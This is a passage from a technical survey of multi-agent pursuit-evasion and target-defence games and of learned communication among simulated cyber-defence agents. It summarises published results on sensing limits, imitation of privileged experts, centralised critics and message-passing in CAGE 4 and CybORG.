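With k = 1, the defenders see x and y but not z, and three are enough. They wait at nodes 2, 3 and 4. If the attacker appears at x, they shift to 1, 2 and 3, so every node it can step onto has a guard. If it retreats to z, they return to 2, 3 and 4, from which they can reach 3, 4 and 5 in time if it appears at y.

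With k = 0, the defenders see an attacker only once it is on the path. Until then, they can't tell whether it is at x or y, and any node they leave empty is next to one of the two. So they need a guard on all five nodes.

The table gives the number of defenders needed against one attacker, for this path and for one of 23 nodes.

| Sensing distance k | 5 nodes | 23 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 23 |
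| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 to 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 3 | 3 |

On the longer path, seeing one step beyond the path reduces the number of defenders needed by eight, but extending the range from five steps to eight does not reduce it at all. A range of ten steps is as good as seeing the whole graph.

Chen and colleagues assume that one controller moves all the defending units, so they limit sensing but not communication. The platoons hardly need to communicate with each other, though, because any stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. The theorem therefore applies to each segment separately, and a platoon can guard its segment using only what is visible nearby. The three members of a platoon must still share what they see and move together. The theorem also assumes that attackers move no faster than defenders and that sensors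 detect every attacker within range.

### Intruders that cannot see far

Attackers also have limited sensors, which a defender can exploit. *Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (Pourghorban, Dorothy and colleagues, 2022) studies one defender guarding a circular target. Sensors around the target let the defender see every intruder within a wide ring, but an intruder notices the defender only within a distance ρ. The defender moves at speed 1 and the intruders at ν < 1. Intruders arrive one at a time from random directions, and the next appears as soon as the defender captures the current one or it reaches the target.

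Each encounter has up to two phases. In the partial-information phase, only the defender sees its opponent, so the intruder heads straight for the centre of the target. The full-information phase begins when the defender comes within the intruder's sensing range, ρ.

From then on, the outcome depends on the Apollonius circle, which encloses all the points that the intruder can reach before the defender. If the circle overlaps the target, the intruder gets through. If it does not, and it also lies entirely within the ring, the defender can capture the intruder on or very near the circle, whatever the intruder does. When the intruder first notices the defender, the two are exactly ρ apart, so the circle's radius is

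ρ · ν / (1 − ν²)

Because the intruder cannot detect the defender beyond its sensing range, the defender can choose when and from which side to be detected, and therefore where the circle lies. A shorter sensing range also makes the circle smaller, which leaves the intruder less room to manoeuvre once it notices the defender.

The defender's best choice is a circle that just touches the target. The intruder then can't win, but it can still help the next one by running to the point of the circle farthest from the target, which draws the defender out of position. If the next intruder comes from a direction the defender can't cover in time, the defender lets it through and returns to the centre. From there it is certain to catch the one after that.

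Let p be the probability that a defender drawn out in this way can catch the next intruder. A run of captures then averages 1/(1 − p) intruders and ends with one breach, so in the long run the defender catches a fraction 1/(2 − p) of all intruders.

One set of simulations used a target of radius 5, sensors reaching 10 units beyond its edge, ν = 0.8 and ρ = 1. The circle has a radius of about 2.2, and the intruder can draw the defender out to 9.4 units from the centre. The formulas give p ≈ 0.64 and a long-run capture share of about 73%. In 100 simulated runs of 200 intruders each, the average stayed very close to this prediction. If the intruders could see only half as far, they could draw the defender out to only 7.2 units. The defender could still reach an intruder from any direction in time from there, so it would catch them all.

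The defence can compensate for intruders that sense farther by extending its own sensing range. Pourghorban and colleagues found that, at ν = 0.75, the defence needs about 2.5 extra units of sensing range around the target for each unit added to the intruders' range.

These results assume that an intruder will head straight for the target if it sees nothing. The researchers argue that a detour would only give the defender more time, but they do not prove it. The defender also has no sensors of its own and relies on an instant, perfect link to sensors around the target, so if that link failed, only the intruder could see its opponent.

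*Target Defense against Periodically Arriving Intruders* (Pourghorban and Maity, 2023) uses the same two phases for intruders that arrive at regular intervals. *Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2022 paper, studies vehicles that can't turn on the spot. It also allows for an intruder that notices the defender from outside the ring, which gives the intruder the information advantage.

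*Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (Pourghorban and Maity, 2025) sets the game in a wedge with solid side walls. Intruders can't come through the walls, so a defender close to one can't use part of its reach. An intruder that can't win therefore has to consider both how close to a wall and how far from the target its capture leaves the defender. The defender should choose the meeting that leaves it the best chance against the next intruder, even if the current one picks the capture point worst for the defender.

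Searching all possible meetings takes too long during play, so the defender again considers only those whose circle just touches the target. With this shortcut, it can miss an intruder that it would have caught with a full search. In 100 simulated runs of 200 intruders each, the defender caught 72.11% of intruders on average, between theoretical bounds of 63.48% and 80.96%. A defender that always ran straight at the intruder did much worse, partly because it did not use the time when the intruder could not see it.

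### When only some defenders see the intruder

In *Cooperative Target Defense under Communication and Sensing Constraints* (Maity and Pourghorban, 2024), a team of defenders must surround its intruder so closely that they all reach it at the same moment. Some defenders can't see the intruder, and each shares position data only with the teammates it is linked to. None of the defenders knows the intruder's speed or plans.

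Let xᵢ be the position of defender i and y the intruder's position. The number wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between defenders i and j, or 0 if they have none, and bᵢ is 1 if defender i senses the intruder and 0 if not. At every moment, each defender computes

gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) + bᵢ (y − xᵢ)

and moves at full speed in the direction of gᵢ. A defender that senses the intruder is drawn both to it and to its linked teammates. One that doesn't is drawn only to its teammates, so with a single link it simply follows that teammate.

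The matrix W, which describes the whole team, has off-diagonal entries −wᵢⱼ and diagonal entries Σⱼ wᵢⱼ + bᵢ. If ξᵢ = xᵢ − y is defender i's position relative to the intruder, then gᵢ = −(Wξ)ᵢ.

To prove that the team succeeds, Maity and Pourghorban follow a single quantity:

V = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ ξᵢ · ξⱼ

With links of strength 1, V is the sum of the squared distances between linked defenders, plus the squared distance from each sensing defender to the intruder. If the links connect the team and at least one member senses the intruder, V is zero only when everyone has reached it. The proof compares how fast the two sides can change √V:

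1. The defenders reduce √V at a rate of at least v·√λ, where v is the speed of the slowest defender and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of W.
2. The intruder's movement changes only its distances to the m defenders that sense it. If its speed is u, it can increase √V at a rate of at most u·√m.
3. If v·√λ is larger than u·√m, √V keeps falling and reaches zero no later than √V₀ / (v·√λ − u·√m), where V₀ is the value of V at the start.

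Capture is therefore certain if

u / v < √(λ / m)

To protect the target, the team must also finish before the intruder reaches it. It is enough for the time limit in step 3 to be no longer than the intruder's shortest travel time to the target.

The table applies the condition to four equally fast defenders with links of strength 1.

| Links | Who senses the intruder | λ | Intruder's speed must be below |
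|---|---|---|---|
| All linked to one another | All four | 1 | 0.5 of theirs |
| All linked to one another | One | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| In a line | One of the two inner members | 0.173 | 0.416 |
| In a line | One end member | 0.121 | 0.347 |

If all four defenders are linked, the team's limit is almost as high when one of them senses the intruder as when all of them do. Losing links does more harm when only one defender has a sensor, because information and movement then have to pass down the line. Moving the sensor from the end of the line to an inner position recovers more than half of the difference. In simulations, changing the links also affected the starting positions from which the intruder got through more than changing which defenders could sense it.

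The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a faster intruder may still lose. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, and the actual captures were much quicker than the guaranteed time. In one simulation, four defenders, all linked and sensing, captured an intruder moving at a tenth of their speed after 14.01 time units, while the formula guaranteed capture only by 48.41. In other simulations, the team captured an intruder moving at 0.6 of the defenders' speed, above every limit in the table, from many starting positions. The table therefore gives speeds at which capture is certain, and the team's real limits may be considerably higher.

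The guarantee also depends on every linked teammate truthfully reporting its exact, current position. A single false report can draw the others off course, as it can in a consensus algorithm.

Maity and Pourghorban assume that the links connect the whole team. If a group of defenders loses its links to the rest and none of its members senses the intruder, λ is 0, and the condition fails no matter how slowly the intruder moves. The group's members can still find one another, but the rule doesn't direct them to the intruder. Since capture requires every defender, better sensors on other defenders can't make up for the lost links.

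## What happens when defenders learn from a teacher that sees everything

The exact solutions for guarding an area take every position as input. A defender with a local view can't observe all these positions, but they are available in a simulator. Designers can therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the learning algorithm has the full state and every defender's observations during training, but each trained defender acts only on its local history.

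The two main ways to use the state are to train the defenders to imitate an expert that sees all of it, and to use it only for scoring the defenders' actions while they learn by trial and error.

### Copying an expert

Imitation repeats three steps over many simulated situations:

1. The simulator generates a state, and the expert chooses an action for every defender.
2. Each defender's neural network receives only what that defender would know, and outputs a probability for each action.
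3. The learning algorithm adjusts the networks to make the expert's actions more probable.

A common measure of the remaining error is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −E[ Σᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ* | hᵢ) ]

where aᵢ* is the expert's action for defender i and hᵢ is that defender's local history. The loss is lowest when the defender chooses each action as often as the expert does, given that history:

πᵢ(a | hᵢ) = P(aᵢ* = a | hᵢ)

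This is why defenders that copy the expert at the three gates split evenly between the two gates they can't rule out. They win only 5/12 of the time, while a plan built for their limited views wins 2/3 of the time.

The loss treats each defender separately, so it does not measure whether their choices fit together. Suppose each defender must instead make a fixed choice when it sees nothing. Four plans then agree with the expert equally often:

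| Defender 1, seeing nothing, goes to | Defender 2, seeing nothing, goes to | Each defender agrees with the expert | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 2/3 of the time | 2/3 |
| B | C | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 |
| C | A | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 |
| C | C | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 |

The imitators in effect pick one of these plans at random in each episode, so their result is the average of the last column, 5/12. Counting disagreements with the expert can't identify the best plan. Cross-entropy gives that plan an infinite loss because it assigns probability zero to an action the expert sometimes takes. More training data would not help, since the imitators already match the expert as closely as their views allow.

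An expert that sees everything also never needs to look for information, so its imitators don't learn to look either. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard test problem called Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Each agent can open a door or listen, and an agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The team's reward is 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, −100 if they open different doors, and −2 for each round of listening.

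An expert that knows where the tiger is opens the safe door at once. Agents that copy it without knowing where the tiger is each open a door at random, and the team loses 57.5 on average. If both agents always opened the same door without listening, the team would lose only 15 on average. In CAGE 4, an expert that knew which machines the attacker had compromised would likewise never spend two steps examining a suspicious one.

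*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that imitation does work, with polynomial amounts of data and computing time, under the deterministic filter condition. Roughly, an agent that knows the current state must be able to work out the next one exactly from its own action and its next observation. It can then keep track of the state and do what the expert would do. Defender 1 at the gates does not meet this condition, because when it sees nothing, both B and C remain possible.

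### Perimeter teams that imitated an expert

Messages can give the imitators the information they lack. At the gates, copying the expert works if each defender sends the other one bit. The early experiments on learned perimeter defence also relied on messages.

In *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*, Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained defenders on a circle to imitate the matching strategy that uses all positions. Each defender knew its own position and those of the intruders it could see, but could not see its teammates. It broadcast a short message to the whole team and then chose to run clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers trained the messages and movements together, so the defenders learned what to send.

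The defenders were tested with two fields of view. With a 360-degree view, each defender saw every intruder and lacked only its teammates' positions. When each defender sent one 8-bit number, the team performed nearly as well as the expert, and longer messages helped little. The defenders had learned to send their own position as an angle, which eight bits can express to within about 1.4 degrees.

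When defenders had an outward-facing 180-degree view, only one of them might see an intruder, and some intruders were visible to none of them. The team still performed nearly as well as the expert with two 8-bit numbers per message. Without messages, both versions did poorly. One reason is that a distant intruder can change a defender's best move, because the expert may have to reassign several defenders in turn.

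The networks trained on teams of up to nine defenders. They stayed close to the expert up to that size and gradually fell behind as teams grew larger. In one game with 15 defenders and 15 intruders, the team with the 180-degree view missed three intruders and the expert missed one. Every message reached every teammate intact, so the experiment limited the size of messages but not their range or reliability.

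Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Agent Perimeter Defense*, added a limit on communication range. Their defenders moved over a dome while intruders approached on the ground at the same speed. Each defender had a 180-degree view and used the positions of up to ten intruders. It could exchange information with up to three teammates within a distance of 1, equal to the dome's radius for a team of ten. The researchers trained a graph neural network on teams of ten, using cross-entropy loss. In this network, each defender combines its own data with what its neighbours send.

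The table shows averages over ten trials. The greedy defenders in the last column pooled what they saw with their neighbours, but each then chose the intruder it was best placed to stop, whatever the others chose.

| Defenders | Intruders caught | Captures as a share of the expert's | Captures relative to greedy defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 1.14 times |
| 4 | 50% | 87% | 1.05 times |
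| 6 | 53% | 89% | 1.14 times |
| 8 | 63% | 91% | 1.25 times |
| 10 | 63% | 95% | 1.21 times |
| 20 | 53% | not measured | 1.13 times |
| 40 | 59% | not measured | 1.59 times |
| 100 | 54% | not measured | 1.51 times |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the network generalises to large teams. It still caught more than half of the intruders, but they had no expert to compare it with above ten defenders because they computed the expert's matching by exhaustive search. Much faster methods exist, so the gap to the expert at 100 defenders could be measured, but it remains unknown. They also enlarged the dome as the team grew, which kept the density of defenders constant and made a large game look much like a small one to each defender.

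Thousif, Velhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Decentralized Spike-based Learning Framework for Sequential Capture*, also compared learned defenders with an expert. They gave each defender its own spiking neural network (one whose neurons exchange brief pulses) and trained each network separately, from its defender's point of view.

### Scoring actions with a critic

Actor-critic methods use the full state without copying an expert. Each defender has an actor, the policy that it will later use on its own. The critic is a second network that exists only during training, which goes as follows:

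1. The actors play in the simulator, each on its own local history.
2. The critic estimates Q, the total future reward the team can expect after the actions it took.
3. Each actor shifts towards the actions with higher scores.
4. When training ends, the designers discard the critic and keep the actors.

Actor i changes its parameters in the direction

gᵢ ∝ E[ Q · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

where ∇ log πᵢ is the change that makes the chosen action more likely. Because Q measures the team's reward and not agreement with an expert, this method can repair the imitators' mistake at the gates. Suppose defender 2 goes to A with probability q when it sees nothing. Defender 1, seeing nothing, wins half the time by going to B and (1 − q)/2 of the time by going to C. B is better whenever q is above zero, so defender 1 shifts towards B. By the same reasoning, defender 2 shifts towards A, and the pair arrives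 at the plan that wins 2/3.

A critic can receive more information than the actor it trains. Lyu and colleagues prove how this affects the gradient if the critic's estimates are exact.

| What the critic receives | Is the gradient right on average? | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's own history | Yes | Lowest of the three unbiased kinds |
| All defenders' histories | Yes | The same or higher |
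| All histories and the state | Yes | The same or higher again |
| The state alone | Not in general | When unbiased, at least that of a critic with all histories |

The variance grows because the actor can't use the extra detail. When defender 1 sees nothing and goes to B, a critic that receives only defender 1's history always scores that move 1/2. A critic that receives the state scores it 1 if the attack is at B and 0 if it is at C. The average is the same, but defender 1 needs more episodes to find it.

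A critic that receives everyone's histories also doesn't help a team escape a poor plan. Lyu and colleagues show this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first and 5 if both choose the third, but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If both start by choosing at random, the first action earns agent 1 an average of −6.3 and the third earns 3.7, so agent 1 moves towards the third, as does agent 2.

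The joint critic's estimates include the payoff of 11, but each actor's gradient averages over its teammate's current behaviour. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents settled on the third action and earned 5. A single controller choosing for both agents always found the payoff of 11.

### When the critic lacks the history

A critic that receives only the state can be wrong even on average. Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger listen twice, and each then opens the door that its own reports favour. The expected reward at the start is −16.175. The state consists only of the tiger's position, which listening doesn't change, so a state-only critic gives listening a score of −18.175 whether or not the agents have already listened.

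The error becomes much larger once the agents have learned something about where the tiger is. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door is worth 19.93 on average, so listening once more and then opening it is worth about 18. The state-only critic still gives −18.175. Averaging over the tiger's possible positions cannot correct this, because the critic's score is the same for each position.

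*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) describes the same problem in single-agent training. The agent's future actions depend on its history, which the state does not reveal. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that two influential methods, MADDPG and COMA, popularized state-only critics on the intuition that the true state would help with partial observability.

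The bias is absent at the gates, where each defender acts only once. It is small when a reactive policy does well because the latest observation contains nearly everything a defender needs. Lyu and colleagues found this in many popular benchmarks, including several StarCraft scenarios where distant units rarely matter. A state-only critic that works on these benchmarks may fail in a network where an agent must remember an alert or the action it started four steps ago.

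The simplest way to remove the bias is to give the critic both the state and all the histories. However, a simulator may not provide the full state, and much of that state may be irrelevant. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient remains unbiased when the critic is conditioned on any privileged signal that depends on the state. The paper also proposes two tests for choosing signals, one before training and one after. In its experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

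Cai and colleagues propose another repair, an algorithm that uses the states available in training to learn which states are likely after a given history and weights the critic's scores by those probabilities. They analyse problems in which observations are noisy but always carry some information about the state. Earlier algorithms with guarantees for such problems did not use the state in training, and the samples and computing time they needed both grew quasi-polynomially, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. With the state, a polynomial number of samples is enough, though the computing time is still quasi-polynomial.

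So the main proven benefit is that the team needs less experience. Cai and colleagues note that without such structure, learning the best policy is as hard as planning, even for a single agent that sees the true states after each episode. They extend their guarantees to several agents that share part of their information. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), there is little theory beyond such results for methods between pure imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning.

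### Centralised against independent critics

In theory, a critic that receives only one defender's history gives the steadiest gradient. That ranking changes in practice because real critics are never exactly right, and this critic's values are the hardest to learn. Lyu and colleagues compared the different kinds of critic on many standard tasks, usually with 20 runs each.

On most tasks, independent critics performed the same as a joint critic, which sees every agent's history. Independent critics did better in Dec-Tiger, where teams with the joint critic stopped listening and always opened the same agreed door. They also did better in a pursuit task when the grid grew from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12, which gave the joint critic many more combinations of histories to handle.

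State-only critics gave the best results in most of the StarCraft scenarios. In one box-pushing task, the team earned a reward of 100 with state-only critics and 10 with history-based critics, apparently because the state-only critics' bias happened to push the agents out of a poor plan. Lyu and colleagues generally prefer a critic that uses both the histories and the state. It has the highest variance in theory, but its values are easier to learn. If no simulator is available for centralised training, they recommend independent critics.

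In a more recent study of perimeter defence, *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 10 to 50 defenders to intercept attackers in three dimensions, with wind and 16 types of vehicle dynamics. Their method summarises teammates' actions as a weighted average, and the critic gives the most weight to the most relevant teammates. Teams of 20 defenders intercepted 65.75% of attackers with this method, compared with 42.08% with an earlier averaging method.

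Wang and colleagues also flew two small drones against two others. Defenders trained with independent critics succeeded 98.67% of the time, and defenders trained with a centralised version of the same algorithm succeeded 87.38% of the time. The centralised results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Two defenders also have little to coordinate. The researchers' own method reached 98.78%, practically the same as the independent critics.

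These defenders also faced much less uncertainty than the imitators of 2019 and 2023. A central algorithm assigned each defender an intruder, and each defender observed the relative position of every teammate. They only had to learn how to fly to a known target without colliding.

Two more learned assignment policies for perimeter defence appeared in 2026. Vijay and colleagues did not compare their message-free rule with either, because both policies rely on messages and need offline training on a chosen range of scenarios. Their results therefore do not show whether defenders trained to work without messages could beat a simple rule that needs no training.

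## What simulated network defenders gain from messages

Defenders of simulated networks appear to depend on messages less than the perimeter teams that imitated an expert, which needed messages to do well. In CAGE 4, a team that didn't use its message channel still finished fifth of 14, and in a direct test, messages between defenders brought no lasting benefit. Messages look more valuable in some smaller networks, and in a version of CAGE 4 where the attackers, rather than the defenders, learn to communicate.

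### Five defenders and three mission phases

*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues) presents CAGE 4 as a test of whether teams of learning agents can defend enterprise networks that are too large for a single agent. In TTCP's scenario, a hostile country attacks the network of a military base that coordinates drone patrols. The network has four parts, connected by the internet.

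| Part | Zones | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed network A | Restricted Zone A, Operational Zone A | One per zone |
| Deployed network B | Restricted Zone B, Operational Zone B | One per zone |
| Headquarters | Public access, administration, office | One for all three |
| Contractor network | Drone control | None |

The layout changes each episode. A zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and each machine runs one to five services. The attackers start in the contractor network and always keep a foothold there, so a new intrusion can begin at any time. A user who opens a phishing email can also let an attacker into another zone.

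Most defenders receive 92 numbers at each step, including 32 message bits from their four teammates. The headquarters defender receives 210. A defender can analyse a machine, set up a decoy service, remove malicious processes (which takes three steps), restore a machine to a known good state, or block and reopen traffic with another zone (which takes one step).

An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. No mission has priority in phase 1, the mission in network A has priority in phase 2A, and the mission in network B has priority in phase 2B. The phase also determines which zones should be connected. In phase 1, Operational Zone A connects only to Restricted Zone A, which also connects to headquarters, the contractor network, Restricted Zone B and the internet. In phase 2A, Operational Zone A should be cut off completely, and Restricted Zone A should connect only to headquarters. Each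 defender sees the intended connections and the actual state of its firewalls, and has to make the two match.

The team starts with 0 points and can only lose them. It loses points when users can't work or reach a service, when they use a compromised service, and when an attacker disrupts a service. The table gives some of the penalties per event.

| Zone | User can't work, phase 1 | User can't work, phase 2A | Disrupted or compromised service, phase 1 | Disrupted or compromised service, phase 2A |
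|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Zone A | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Headquarters | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both zones of network B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A user can't work while a defender is restoring the machine. If the user tries to work at every step, the defender loses up to 5 points by restoring a machine in Operational Zone A in phase 1, and up to 50 in phase 2A. Defenders therefore benefit from finding intruders before the mission starts.

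### An intrusion that crosses two zones

Suppose an attacker in the contractor network heads for Operational Zone A during phase 1. It has to go through Restricted Zone A, which has a different defender. If every action succeeds, the attack runs as follows:

1. In steps 1 to 10, the attacker lists the machines in Restricted Zone A (one step), slowly scans one of them (three), exploits a service on it (four) and takes full control of it (two).
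2. In steps 11 to 20, it uses that machine to do the same in Operational Zone A.
3. When phase 2A begins, it starts disrupting the service on the second machine. Each disruption takes two steps and costs the team 10 points.

TTCP lists a chance of detection only for scans. Without messages, the defender of Operational Zone A can't get an alert until the scan in its own zone ends at step 14. Because the scan is slow, the defender gets no alert three times in four. When it does get one, it has four steps to react before the attacker breaks in at step 18.

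The defender of Operational Zone A has a teammate in Restricted Zone A that may already have had an alert at step 4. If the teammate passes this on, the defender has up to 14 steps to react. When alerts are shared, the chance that the defender gets a warning from at least one of the two scans rises from 25% to 44%.

The defender can use the time to block traffic from Restricted Zone A. In phase 1, the block also cuts off users who need the connection, so a warning helps the defender decide whether blocking is worth the disruption. In phase 2A, users no longer try to connect between the two zones, so the defender should block the traffic with or without a warning.

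False alerts make warnings less useful. If a zone has 16 machines and all their users are active, at least one false alert occurs in about 15% of steps, or 74 steps per episode. A bit that means only "suspicious activity in my zone" would be on that often even without an attack. The sender can check the machine first, but that takes two of the 14 steps.

### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

Researchers usually compare new CAGE 4 defenders with KEEP or H-MARL Expert, because trained teams for both are publicly available. KEEP represents a defender's observations as a graph of machines, files, ports and routers, and uses a graph neural network to select the action. H-MARL Expert divides the work into subtasks, such as investigating and recovering machines, and trains a separate policy for each. A fixed rule based on expert knowledge determines which policy acts.

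The table gives published scores from Rice and colleagues. A score is the average total reward per episode against the standard attacker.

| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,592.68 |
| KEEP | −193.68 |
| H-MARL with a learned rule for choosing subtasks | −181.62 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 |
| Winner of the competition | −113.81 |

KEEP was the highest-placed entry whose designers released it. H-MARL Expert came out after the competition and would have finished third.

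*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that KEEP's entry in CAGE 4 did not use the message channel, although Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group had announced the challenge as one in which agents "must coordinate & communicate their strategy". A team can therefore avoid about 97% of the losses of an undefended network without exchanging messages during play. KEEP's defenders are still somewhat coordinated, because training fixes all their policies in advance and every defender knows the current phase.

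KEEP's result does not show that messages are useless, because measuring their value would require training KEEP with and without them under the same conditions. Castro and colleagues retrained KEEP with messages, and it scored −493 on average. But they ran only two episodes per condition and averaged over several kinds of attacker, so this figure is not comparable with −193.68.

H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP isn't evidence about messages either. In their own runs, Rice and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the gap came from penalties for restoring machines, which KEEP does twice as often as H-MARL Expert.

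H-MARL Expert and the winning entry make extra use of each defender's local history. The simulator reports an alert only at the step when it occurs, but both entries keep the alert on record until the defender has removed the malicious processes or restored the machine.

### A direct test in CAGE 4

Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, trained CAGE 4 defenders without messages and with three hand-designed formats:

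- an eight-bit code for the action that the sender intends to take
- two bits that signal malicious activity in the sender's zone
- eight bits that give the number of infected processes (four bits) and of suspicious events (four bits)

The experiments tested the formats with independent critics and with a centralised critic, and averaged the results over five training runs. None of the formats brought a significant benefit, and the two-bit format made the team perform worse. The two eight-bit formats helped early in training, but the teams without messages caught up.

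The researchers suggest that the messages may not have been useful enough, or that the defenders settled too early on policies that more information could not improve. False alerts may also have contributed to the two-bit format's poor result, because the format does little to help the receiver tell a serious warning from a routine one.

These teams were also weaker than the best CAGE 4 entries. Adding memory to their neural networks made them slightly worse, even though alerts disappear after one step, so remembering them ought to help. The trained defenders often kept analysing a machine after the attacker had taken full control of it. A defender that responds badly to alerts in its own zone is unlikely to gain much from a report about another zone. The experiment shows that adding messages to a standard learning method is not enough, but a stronger team might still benefit from them.

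### Letting defenders learn what to send

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) leaves the meaning of the messages to the defenders. Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, applied it to small networks in CybORG, the simulator behind CAGE 4. It works in three steps:

1. At each step of play, a defender's neural network outputs a value for every possible action and one real number, which is its message.
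2. During training, the teammates' networks receive this number as an input. Because the number can vary continuously, the learning algorithm can calculate how a small change in it would have affected the teammates' errors, and it adjusts the sender to reduce them.
3. After training, the defender rounds the number to a single bit. If the bit is 0, it doesn't need to send anything.

Each subnet had one defender, and a scripted attacker tried to reach an important server. Contractor and colleagues compared DIAL with QMIX, a method that uses the global state in training and has no learned messages. The table gives the average reward in each setting, where 0 is a perfect defence.

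| Setting | DIAL with one-bit messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 95% detection rate | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Small network, 50% detection rate | −8.2 | −7.3 |
| The same, and a message lets the receiver analyse machines | −6.4 | −7.1 |
| The same, and defenders can block traffic | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| The same, with a user who causes false alerts | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Large network, with blocking | −26.4 | −43.4 |

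DIAL overtook QMIX only after the rules for analysing machines changed. At first, a defender could analyse a machine only after seeing a threat in its own subnet. From the third setting on, it could also do so after receiving a message from a teammate. QMIX defenders receive no such messages, so they apparently still had to wait for their own alerts. Some of DIAL's advantage may therefore come from being able to analyse a machine at the right time, regardless of the message's content.

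The two methods also differ in how they learn, and DIAL's networks had hidden layers twice as wide. Contractor and colleagues did not test DIAL with the messages switched off, which would have isolated their effect. They also do not state how many times they trained each team. Longer messages did not improve the results, so one bit was enough for whatever the defenders gained from communicating.

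### Letting defenders learn whom to tell

The CommFormer method learns which defenders to link. A team of N defenders has N² possible one-way links, including one from each defender to itself, and the designer sets the share that may be active. Each defender learns how much weight to give the information it receives. The defenders then choose actions one after another, with earlier choices informing later ones. This takes more communication within a step than the single broadcast in CAGE 4.

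Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026), in *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested CommFormer on six machines in two subnets, with one defender per subnet. CommFormer's average reward during training was −6.54, compared with −7.9 for DIAL, and it found a good policy nearly four times faster. The rewards varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.11 and 14.39 respectively, and Popa and colleagues do not state the number of training runs. Both methods use messages, so the comparison does not show how much messages help.

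Popa and colleagues' next scenario shows more clearly when a team needs messages. It added a firewall agent that could only block traffic and could see only which subnets were already blocked. In one logged case, a subnet defender detected a scan and alerted the firewall agent, which then blocked the subnet. Without a message, the firewall agent would have had no sign of the attack. The average reward was −9.18, somewhat worse than the original team's.

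Another experiment used one defender per machine alongside the firewall agent. Training became unstable, and the rewards had to be changed. In the logs, defenders that had seen nothing still analysed and restored machines because of what their teammates had observed.

Messages were essential in these scenarios because of how the researchers had divided the work. The firewall agent could stop an attack but not see one, so it relied on its teammates to report attacks. In CAGE 4, by contrast, each defender controls its own firewalls and gets the alerts from the machines behind them, so it can often act without help.

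### Asking a teammate

In most communication methods, the sender decides what to send. In Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, the receiver asks for information:

1. The receiver considers what it knows and chooses a subnet to ask about.
2. It chooses the teammate that seems best placed to answer, and sends the request.
3. The teammate selects the most relevant machine it knows in that subnet and returns its record of the machine unchanged. In CAGE 4, this is five numbers.

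Zhao and colleagues used CAGE 4 to train six attackers to cooperate against a team of defenders with fixed policies. The table compares HiComm against sending no messages, two earlier methods (CACOM and T2MAC), and giving each attacker every teammate's complete view. Higher rewards mean more damage to the network.

| Communication between attackers | Reward with independent critics | Reward with a centralised critic | Data received per attacker and episode |
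|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,436 | 990 | 0 |
| CACOM | 1,517 | 1,692 | 37–41 KB |
| T2MAC | 1,623 | 1,554 | 134–144 KB |
| HiComm | 1,527 | 1,941 | about 8 KB |
| Every teammate's complete view | 1,763 | 2,110 | 8,421 KB |

With a centralised critic, HiComm recovered 85% of the difference between having no messages and having complete views. With independent critics, it recovered only 28%, less than T2MAC. The gain was larger with the centralised critic partly because attackers without messages did much worse with that critic than with independent ones. HiComm's best result is almost double the 990 that attackers without messages earned with the same critic, but only 35% above the best result without messages.

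HiComm barely helped the attackers disrupt services, their main objective. With the centralised critic, it increased successful disruptions over 100 test episodes from 232 to 246, so most of the extra reward came from other harm to users. The results include no measure of how much they vary between training runs.

Zhao and colleagues report that HiComm needs up to 23 times less data than the earlier methods in StarCraft, and 5 to 17 times less in CAGE 4. HiComm still sends 8 KB per episode, or about 16 bytes per step. A CAGE 4 defender receives only four bytes per step from its teammates, so HiComm would have to send about a quarter as much to fit this channel.

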